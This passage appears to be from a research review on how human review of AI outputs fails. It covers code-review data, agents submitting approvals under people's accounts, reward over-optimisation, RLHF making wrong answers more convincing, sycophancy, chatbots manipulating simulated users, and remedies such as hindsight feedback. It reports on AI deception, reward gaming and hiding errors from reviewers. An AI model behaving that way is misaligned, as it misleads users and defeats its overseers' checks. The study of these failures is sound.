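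*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study, examined the wording of about 10,000 comments by the same group of reviewers. The average comment was about 17.5 words long at both the beginning and the end. The study found no significant decline in the variety of vocabulary, in references to specific code or in how often comments asked a question or called for action. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but those comments were about as detailed as before. Any reviewers who stopped reading closely might also have stopped commenting, and the wording of the remaining comments wouldn't reveal it.

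### A company that tripled its output

Reviewers can also spend less effort on each change because there are more changes to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data includes 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's labels.

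| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of time for close review and to have approved the other pull requests with less attention. Because the total grew so much, the number of pull requests that received a written human comment still rose by more than half.

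Some reviewers may have had nothing to add because an AI reviewer had already pointed out the problems. This study can't show whether the AI reviews made the human reviewers more accurate. Part of the change also came from company policy rather than habit, because late in the study the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code than with other code in the same period. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the announcement, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge or rejection. The labels weren't assigned at random, so the AI-written changes may have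 been harder. Still, the results fit a general shortage of attention better than leniency towards AI code.

### Why merge and revert rates can stay flat

At the company, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes also fell slightly. These changes are small, but quality could still have declined.

The merge rate depends on reviewers' decisions, so it can't show whether those decisions were right. Suppose 80% of proposed changes are sound, and reviewers approve 97% of the sound ones and 70% of the faulty ones. They merge about 92% of all changes, and 15% of what they merge is faulty. If the share of sound changes falls to 70% and reviewers start to approve 79% of the faulty ones, the merge rate is still about 92%, but 26% of the merged changes are faulty. As He and colleagues note, a steady merge rate means little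 once review has become lenient or automatic.

Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, when people have used the code. But someone has to notice the fault and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. A 2% revert rate could mean that 4% of merged changes are faulty and the team undoes half of those, or that 8% are faulty and the team undoes a quarter. When fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults, so inattention can keep the revert rate down.

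A team that merges a change with an obvious fault, such as one that stops the product from working, will probably undo or repair it quickly. The steady revert rate is therefore reasonable evidence against a sudden large increase in broken code. It is much weaker evidence against an increase in security holes or hard-to-maintain code, since those may take years to cause trouble.

He and colleagues also checked whether AI-written code led to more repairs. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. Developers who merged AI-written code seem to have been busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repair work. The researchers couldn't see which files each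 fix changed, so they couldn't link the fixes to particular faults.

### Conflicting counts from public projects

Studies of public projects often find that people merge agents' pull requests quickly and with little discussion, but this depends on how the agent submitted the work. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) separated pull requests that agents opened from their own accounts from those that people opened with an agent's help, and checked whether those people had already written code in the project. The table covers only merged pull requests.

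| Who opened it | Comments per pull request | No feedback from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 3.25 | 2% | 2.4 days |
| Person with an agent, major contributor | 0.68 | 61% | 1.0 days |
| Person with an agent, no earlier code | 0.18 | 87% | 0.2 days |
| Person alone, major contributor | 2.58 | 15% | 2.3 days |
| Person alone, no earlier code | 2.99 | 23% | 3.7 days |

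Agents that worked from their own accounts received more comments than people did, and their pull requests took about as long to merge as people's. The pull requests that merged quickly were ones that people submitted with an agent's help. Those people may have checked the agent's code thoroughly before they opened the pull request, and the records would not show it. The researchers suspect that many of these changes were also easy.

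Apparent newcomers received the least scrutiny, which seems odd. Gao and colleagues didn't link accounts that belonged to the same person, so some of these newcomers may have been established maintainers who had used different names for their earlier code. That would also explain how their changes could get into a project within hours.

How a study defines independent review can reverse its result. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' pull requests receive more independent review than human ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. Both definitions are defensible, since the developer didn't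 write the code but did ask for it and may want to see it merged.

The result also depends on whether one counts changes or developers. If one developer merges 90 agent-written changes without review, and nine others merge ten each with review, half of the changes went in unreviewed, but 90% of the developers had all their changes reviewed. In Gao and colleagues' data, 1,797 people opened the agent-assisted pull requests, an average of about 13 each, so a few prolific users could have a large effect on the totals.

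Agarwal and colleagues also found evidence that seems to contradict a general decline in care. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to around 14%, about the same as for human pull requests. They describe this as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, but both results could be correct. Yu and colleagues studied people who did review agents' code, mostly in an earlier period, while the 14% is the share of merged pull requests that nobody reviewed. Projects may have started to review more of the agents' work while each reviewer put less effort into it.

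The mix of agents also affects these comparisons. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 220,612 closed pull requests from public Python projects, 9,428 of them written by agents. Projects merged 90% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 38% of those from Devin. A dataset with more Codex pull requests will therefore make reviewers look more lenient, even if each project behaves the same way.

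The same study compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with as many from people, and found that the agents' changes were about as likely or less likely to introduce bugs. This is some evidence that projects weren't accepting worse code from agents. But the comparison, like a count of reverts, includes only bugs that someone later found. The agents also mostly did repetitive, well-defined tasks.

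Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew. This could mean that reviewers were overloaded, though longer code doesn't always need proportionally more comments. The paper proposes that independent auditors question developers about the work they have accepted.

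All of these studies assume that an approval from a person's account came from that person. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, checked this at his own financial software company by comparing its GitHub records with saved agent sessions. In the last few weeks of the study, his account approved 86 pull requests, and agents submitted every approval. He had made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which. After the company began fully enforcing its review rule, 71 of the 263 merges into its main code relied only on approvals that agents had submitted this way, which GitHub recorded as ordinary approvals by a person.

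## What happens when a model is trained to win approval?

Training a model to win approval can raise approval much more than quality and make the remaining errors harder to spot. Theory gives good reasons to expect this, and several experiments have produced it. The size of the effect in ordinary commercial training is much less certain. In the best-known experiment with human reviewers, false approval rates rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, but a later check of the code found faults that probably made the effect larger.

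### Why selection favours errors

The problem appears even without training. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same question and the user gets the one that a reward model scores highest. That answer is usually better than average, but its score also tends to be too high, because answers that the reward model overrates are more likely to be chosen.

Suppose the true quality of the answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an unrelated error that follows the same curve. On average, half of the top-scoring answer's score then comes from true quality and half from error.

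| Answers to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the share of a score that reflects true quality is the variance of true quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

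In this example, more selection still improves quality, even as the overestimate grows. Quality falls only with a different kind of error. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an invented quotation that makes the answer worthless but earns it an extremely high score. The chance that a batch includes such an answer is 1.6% for 16 answers and 63% for 1,000, and the reward model picks one whenever it is present.

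Gao and colleagues measured the fall in quality experimentally. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of these newly trained models and scored the results with the original reward model. The original model's score rose at first and later fell, while the score that the language model was optimising kept rising.

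For best-of-n sampling, a simple formula fits the judge's score well:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly errors reduce them. The gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25, reached by picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 16 already gives a gain of 0.99, so most of the benefit comes early. The researchers chose the formula after trying up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d.

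Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but more data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model of the process, the average improvement can't exceed:

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, σ is how much true quality varies between answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the bracket sets the limit. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by about 38%. If p is 0.01, the limit starts lower and rises by about 80%, which is still a small gain from a thousand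 times as much data. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

In both studies the judge was an AI model, and its judgements were correct by definition. The results therefore describe what happens when a reward model predicts those judgements badly. They don't cover mistakes by the judge, which more comparisons can't correct.

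### Reviewers who see only part of what happened

A reward model that imitates its reviewers perfectly can still lead training astray if the reviewers don't see everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case mathematically. They separate the true value of a system's behaviour from the value it seems to have to someone who observes only part of it:

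apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose an agent installs some software and the reviewer sees only the log. The agent could behave in three ways, with these invented values:

| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs carefully and leaves a short log | 10 | 7 |
| Installs carelessly and hides the error messages | 4 | 9 |
| Installs less thoroughly to save time for a detailed log | 8 | 8 |

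Training on the reviewer's judgement favours hiding the error messages, since that looks best. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the behaviour looks better because the reviewer overestimates it more. If the agent had no way to hide the messages, training would favour the detailed log, even though the agent does better work with the short one. This is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to stop the reviewer from underestimating its work.

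They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best. The best-looking behaviour has a higher apparent value than the truly best one but a lower true value. By the formula above, this is possible only if its overestimate is larger or its underestimate is smaller.

The reward alone is enough to favour deception, whether or not the agent intends it. But the theorem concerns the behaviour that earns the highest possible reward, and real training may stop well short of that. The theorem also doesn't establish how much value is lost. If the log reliably showed whether the installation worked, the best-looking behaviour might also be the best.

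Reviewers who approve quickly are judging on partial evidence, even when they could see everything. Someone who reads 20 lines of a 400-line change is in much the same position as someone who has access to only those 20 lines.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Many raters like answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a mild preference of this kind into a strong habit. Standard RLHF raises the reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the training fully succeeds, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

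original probability × exp(β × reward)

In this formula, β stands for how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees with it 20% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time. The reward formula in the first section converts this preference into a lead of about 0.41 points for the agreeing answer. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. Although the raters' preference stays at 60%, the model agrees 27% of the time at a β of 1, 65% at 5 and 94% at 10.

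If raters instead chose the correction 60% of the time, the same training with a β of 5 would reduce agreement with the false belief from 20% to 3%. A model that never agreed with the belief before training wouldn't start to, because this kind of training only reweights answers that the model already gives.

Whether training favours agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds across pairs of agreeing and correcting answers, not simply on which answer wins more comparisons, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 5% of the time in a tenth, the average slightly favours correction. Raters who decisively reject the most harmful flattery can therefore offset a slight preference for agreement elsewhere.

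To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions with known answers and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Increasing n made sycophantic answers more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less common where it favoured correction.

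Only the amount of selection changed, so this is good evidence that selection caused the shift. It is weaker evidence about the raters, because the experiment started with already trained reward models and didn't test whether biased human comparisons had produced the models' preferences.

In theory, developers can cancel the effect by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user who is wrong. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.41 points. But developers would need a reliable way to detect such answers during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model optimised against an imperfect detector could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

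### A test with human reviewers

Wen and colleagues tested whether such training also misleads people. They compared the same model before and after RLHF on two tasks, with 250 questions for each. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers were native English speakers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to review each answer. The second was the programming task described earlier. Ten students reviewed the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both models, versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, had 7 billion parameters.

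The study used three sources of reward. The general reward model was trained to predict votes from Chatbot Arena. The task-specific one was trained to predict the judgments of people in an earlier experiment, who had evaluated arguments about the same kind of passage without a time limit. For programming, the study used the crude substitute described in the first section, which rewards any program that passes the two easiest tests.

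| | Passages, general reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. If we assume it didn't change at all, we can calculate from the first two rows where the extra approvals went. In programming, almost all of them went to wrong programs. With the general reward, about 8 of the 9 extra points went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points, but reviewers also rejected more correct answers, so overall approval rose by 6 points.

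The reviewers' comments suggest how wrong answers became more convincing. The passage model invented evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the reviewer cited those figures as a reason to agree.

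The trained programming model wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled code, so reviewers found it harder to follow the logic and relied more on their tests. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the full test set, but its structure was clear enough for a reviewer to see that it had left out a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6% of the full set, but it passed all three tests its reviewer wrote. Reviewers also tended to look for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of those.

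Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the model was trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests with more varied inputs. The higher error rates were also spread across most reviewers, with 76% making more errors on the trained model under the general reward and 71% under the task-specific reward (p = 0.003 in both cases).

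As a control, the researchers trained the models again, rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed every test. Reviewers judged a random 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose only a little or fell, and the false approval rate rose much less than with the original rewards. This is the study's best evidence that how much RLHF makes errors more convincing depends on how well the reward tracks correctness.

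Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, where guessing would score 50%. On the model trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deliberately trained misbehaviour may therefore miss misbehaviour that training produces unintentionally.

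### How much of the result survives a closer look

The study used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, which were far weaker than current ones. A stronger model might find it easier to earn the reward by being right. The programming setup also nearly guaranteed the result, because it rewarded passing easy tests and the reviewers mostly wrote easy tests. This is a fair model of a careless reviewer, but the reward wasn't learned from human judgements. Only ten programmers took part, and the p-value was 0.049.

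The samples were small too. The researchers first picked 200 of the 250 questions from those that the original and trained models both got right or both got wrong, balancing the two groups, and later reweighted the results to match the ordinary mix. The false approval rates are therefore based on around 100 wrong outputs per model. For programming, the 18-point rise has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 32 points, which doesn't account for the small number of reviewers.

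A more serious challenge came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who had planned to build on the work. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models were not given the passage during training on the passage task. They received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

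The model in training had little more information, because the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. When the researchers checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, it classified 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. Persuasion was therefore almost the only way to earn more reward. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

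They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, although a training curve in the same article shows it rising from 36% to 70%. Reward and accuracy rose together, the opposite of the original pattern.

In a further run, the researchers removed most of the text again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The choice of model or prompts must therefore have contributed to the original decline, although the researchers argue that the missing text entirely explains it.

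Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the general-reward version of the passage task, without human reviewers, so their result doesn't show whether the better-trained model's errors were easier or harder to catch. A model could make fewer errors while the remaining ones become more convincing. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72% while the false approval rate still climbed from 47% to 70%, wrong answers that reviewers approve would fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%. Users would be somewhat better off overall, but worse at recognising the errors that remained.

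The critique notes that in the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off for length, and the model could write at most 384 tokens. The output limit may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became harder to read, but the critique did not test this.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because people with limited time can't check a long article either. That argument is reasonable for the reward model, which stands in for a hurried person. It is less convincing for the model in training, since a developer who wants correct answers would normally let the model read the text. The paper also didn't mention the cuts and described its training as standard practice.

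The passage experiment is therefore good evidence that training produces persuasion when neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to be right, but we can learn little from it about how often this happens when both have that information. This problem weakens the programming result less, though that result depends on a very simple reward and few people. No one seems to have repeated the human part of either experiment.

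Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, offers a mathematical reason why missing information could matter so much. If a reward can't separate right answers from wrong ones, many ways of behaving earn almost the same reward. Even a tiny bonus for sounding persuasive can then determine which one the model learns, so a small change in the reward can cause a sudden, large change in behaviour. Xu uses the findings of Wen and colleagues as an illustration, so the theory helps to explain them but doesn't independently confirm them.

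*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different measure. Evaluators gave the top rating of 5 to more than 80% of the model's responses after RLHF, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also produced more of four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Both changes came with the training, but the comparison doesn't show that evaluators gave higher ratings because of the misleading language.

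### Evidence from products

The best-known case outside the laboratory is the flattering ChatGPT update, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to the company's account, published in May, its automated evaluations had looked good and users in small-scale tests had liked the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Quick approval therefore favoured a model that OpenAI soon judged to be worse.

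The case is weaker evidence about what caused the flattery. The additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI concluded that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That diagnosis is plausible, and the company could see data that outsiders can't. But it published no comparison of the same update with and without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Shapira and colleagues consider such accounts consistent with their theory, but note that the accounts don't separate the effect of a biased reward from that of optimising it.

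In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom could be manipulated into giving high ratings. The chatbots learned to manipulate those users while behaving properly with the others, so an average score or a spot check could easily miss the problem. Because the researchers controlled the training, this is causal evidence, but only about simulated users. Real people might give up on a manipulative chatbot sooner, or not notice the manipulation at all.

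Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues. It accepts that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products, but treats this as importantly different from training on paid annotators' judgements. The difference may matter because users rate answers to their own questions. A user who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that supports it, while an independent annotator may know better. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy, though they haven't tested this.

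*Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study of conversations with Claude, compared real ratings with each conversation's potential to disempower the user, for example by confirming a distorted belief or making a personal decision for them. Conversations with more of this potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings. This is a correlation in existing conversations, and the study didn't test what happens when a model is trained on these ratings.

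In the theory of Shapira and colleagues, training shifts the model between possible answers to the same prompt. Training on those ratings would therefore make the assistant more disempowering only if users prefer the disempowering answer to a better one in the same situation. But the ratings compare different conversations, and people who ask for help with a painful relationship may be more grateful than people who ask for help with a spreadsheet, whatever answer they get. To tell whether the answer or the problem explains the ratings, researchers would have to randomly give users with similar problems different kinds of answer and compare the ratings.

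## Do more time, more skill or later feedback close the gap?

Giving reviewers more time closes much of the gap between their approval and true quality when they can find the evidence by reading. Skilled reviewers probably help with errors that take knowledge to recognise. Waiting for the outcome helps when it appears soon. Adding similar reviewers helps less than one might expect, because people tend to miss the same things.

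### More time

The clearest measurement of how much extra time helps comes from a reading test. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to produce multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens. Five people read each question and its four options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to choose an answer. Another three to five people read the whole text and answered without a time limit.

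The hurried readers got 48% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, while the untimed readers matched the gold label 91% of the time. Both groups came from the same pool of 45 people who had passed a reading test, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers called a question hard if most of its hurried readers got it wrong, and dropped any question that untimed readers found ambiguous or couldn't agree on. Half of the remaining 6,737 questions were hard. New untimed readers, voting in groups of three on a sample of questions, got 89% of the hard ones and 97% of the easy ones right.

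The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because the writers earned a bonus for each question that hurried readers missed and untimed readers could answer. The untimed answers also helped to set the gold label, which inflates the 91%. Hurried readers improved from 40% in the first round to 58% in the last, perhaps because they learned to search the text better, so poor technique may explain part of the early gap.

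Untimed readers spent 50 to 60 minutes on each text, or about three minutes per question, compared with just over a minute for hurried readers. The time per question was this low because each reading was spread over 20 questions. Someone who reads a long document to check a single AI answer spends the full reading time on that answer.

No study seems to have given reviewers of AI outputs different time limits and compared their accuracy. Wen and colleagues used one limit per task, and their programming reviewers made more errors on the trained model's work even though they spent slightly longer on it.

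Records of how long people chose to spend are a poor substitute for such an experiment. Raters in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) gave high ratings to AI answers faster than low ones, perhaps because they saw nothing to object to in the answers they rated highly. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 online participants check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct figures.

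### Slower code review

Software engineers have studied the pace of review for much longer. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, that developers had reviewed individually. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers caught more than half of the defects but still missed many.

CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, which uses data from a company that sells a review tool, recommends reviewing fewer than 500 lines an hour and about 200 lines at a time, or 400 at most. Its charts show that reviewers found fewer defects per line when they had more code to review. But large changes may contain fewer defects per line, and a count of the defects found can't rule that out.

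At 200 lines an hour, a developer whose agent writes 2,000 lines a day would need ten hours to review them. Developers can review small changes at this pace, but slowing down may not be enough even for those. The 19-line Codex fix to an audio display, described earlier, would take about six minutes to review, and its owner merged it after four. Measuring whether the fix avoided the repeated calculation would probably have helped more than two extra minutes of reading.

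### More skilled reviewers

How much skill matters depends on the error. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of errors where a number had the wrong digits and about 77% of those where it came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they couldn't spot without understanding the rules for counting emissions. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

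Both of the low figures are worse than a coin flip, so most participants were wrong in the same direction rather than just unsure. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10%, but they were no more accurate than the rest. Specialists would presumably do better on these items, but the study can't show by how much because experts supplied its gold labels. Direct comparisons of experts and lay reviewers on the same AI outputs are hard to find.

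Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate than those who liked it. The sceptics missed fewer errors but rejected more correct figures, which suggests that they were more accurate at least partly because they had a stricter threshold for approval. Strictness helped because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same reviewers might do more harm than good.

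Task design can also shift the threshold for rejecting an output. Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to enter the correct number whenever they rejected a figure. This small extra step made them reject less, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 68% compared with 66%. A review tool that requires a written reason for every rejection but none for an approval may have a similar effect.

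### More reviewers

Averaging several people's estimates has the same limit as a majority vote, because it cancels out individual errors but not shared ones. Suppose a full check would give a program a 40% chance of being correct. Its tidy layout adds 20 points to everyone's estimate, and each reviewer also has a personal error, which is positive as often as negative and typically about 20 points in size. The typical error of the average of n reviewers is then:

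typical error = √(shared bias² + personal error² / n)

| Reviewers | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28 points |
| 4 | 22 points |
| 25 | 20.4 points |
| 100 | 20.1 points |

A single reviewer who ignores the layout has a typical error of 20 points, slightly lower than that of the panel of 100. Finding one reviewer who knows what to look for may therefore be more useful than recruiting many who don't.

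In the reading test, people seem to make some of the same mistakes even without a time limit. If each untimed reader is right 91% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three should be right about 98% of the time. In the study by Pang and colleagues, the majority of new readers was right 93.5% of the time. Three-way splits or mistakes in the gold labels may explain some of the shortfall. Among hurried readers, a majority of five was right on about half of the questions, hardly better than one person.

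*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports a randomised trial during a real project at Lucent Technologies. Over 18 months, developers inspected 88 pieces of a new compiler, each about 300 lines long. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers, and one or two separate inspections. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of inspections significantly changed how many defects the reviewers found per thousand lines, but effort rose with the total number of reviewers. The median inspection took 22 person-hours per thousand lines.

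This doesn't show that one reviewer is enough. The researchers stopped using single inspections by a lone reviewer after seven attempts because those inspections found too few defects. Only 13 inspections had four reviewers, so the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. Porter and colleagues observed that reviewers of the same code often found completely different defects, which suggests that a second reviewer can catch defects the first missed. But much of what the extra reviewers reported may have been of little use, since only 18% of the issues recorded at meetings were real defects and 60% concerned style or readability.

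Some inspection methods give each reviewer a different kind of defect to look for. This could reduce shared blind spots because one person would be assigned to check for security defects, for example, even if no reviewer would otherwise have thought of it. The trial didn't test this, as all its reviewers had the same general instructions.

### Feedback after the outcome

Another remedy is to ask for the rating later, once the user knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer chooses among three products and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Only the chatbot can see the products' features, so the customer can learn about them only by asking.

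Waiting for real customers to find out whether their purchases suited them would be slow and raise ethical problems, so the researchers simulated customers with a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The model consulted the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and said which shop had given better service. In the immediate version, it judged the shops on the conversations alone. In the hindsight version, it was first told whether the products it had chosen met the customer's requirement. The researchers trained chatbots on about 10,000 comparisons of each kind.

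Immediate ratings depend on what the customer expects, and a chatbot can raise expectations by exaggerating. Exaggerating can't change the simulated outcome if the simulator isn't given the conversation. In theory, even an inaccurate simulator can help, as long as the chatbot can't influence its mistakes.

The researchers measured actual benefit by giving a customer 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest product that met the requirement divided by the price paid. In simulated tests of one small model, the average benefit was −0.71 after training on immediate feedback and 0.18 after training with hindsight. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, the benefit was still 0.12.

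The researchers then had 200 people shop in ten scenarios, half with each type of chatbot. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers then chose to keep or return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
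|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, customers of the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing, yet they were about as satisfied as the other group until they learned the outcome. Their immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with how much they actually benefited. No one in this study used an untrained chatbot, so the evidence that immediate feedback made the advice worse comes from the simulations.

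Feedback given in hindsight reflects only what the customer finds out. Liang and colleagues report a failure case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, which met the requirement, and would never have learned that the cheaper one also did. A fuller version of the method also reveals facts about the options the customer didn't choose.

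Hindsight also misses whatever happens after the simulation ends. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far this can distort the comparison of two models:

largest error = γ^(N+1) × range / (1 − γ)

N is the number of steps of hindsight, and the range is the difference between the best and worst value a single step can have. γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With a range of 1 and a γ of 0.9, 50 steps of hindsight reduce the largest possible error from 9 to 0.05. With a γ of 0.99, where later events matter almost as much as early ones, the same 50 steps reduce it only from 99 to 60. A security hole that an attacker finds after two years is closer to the second case.

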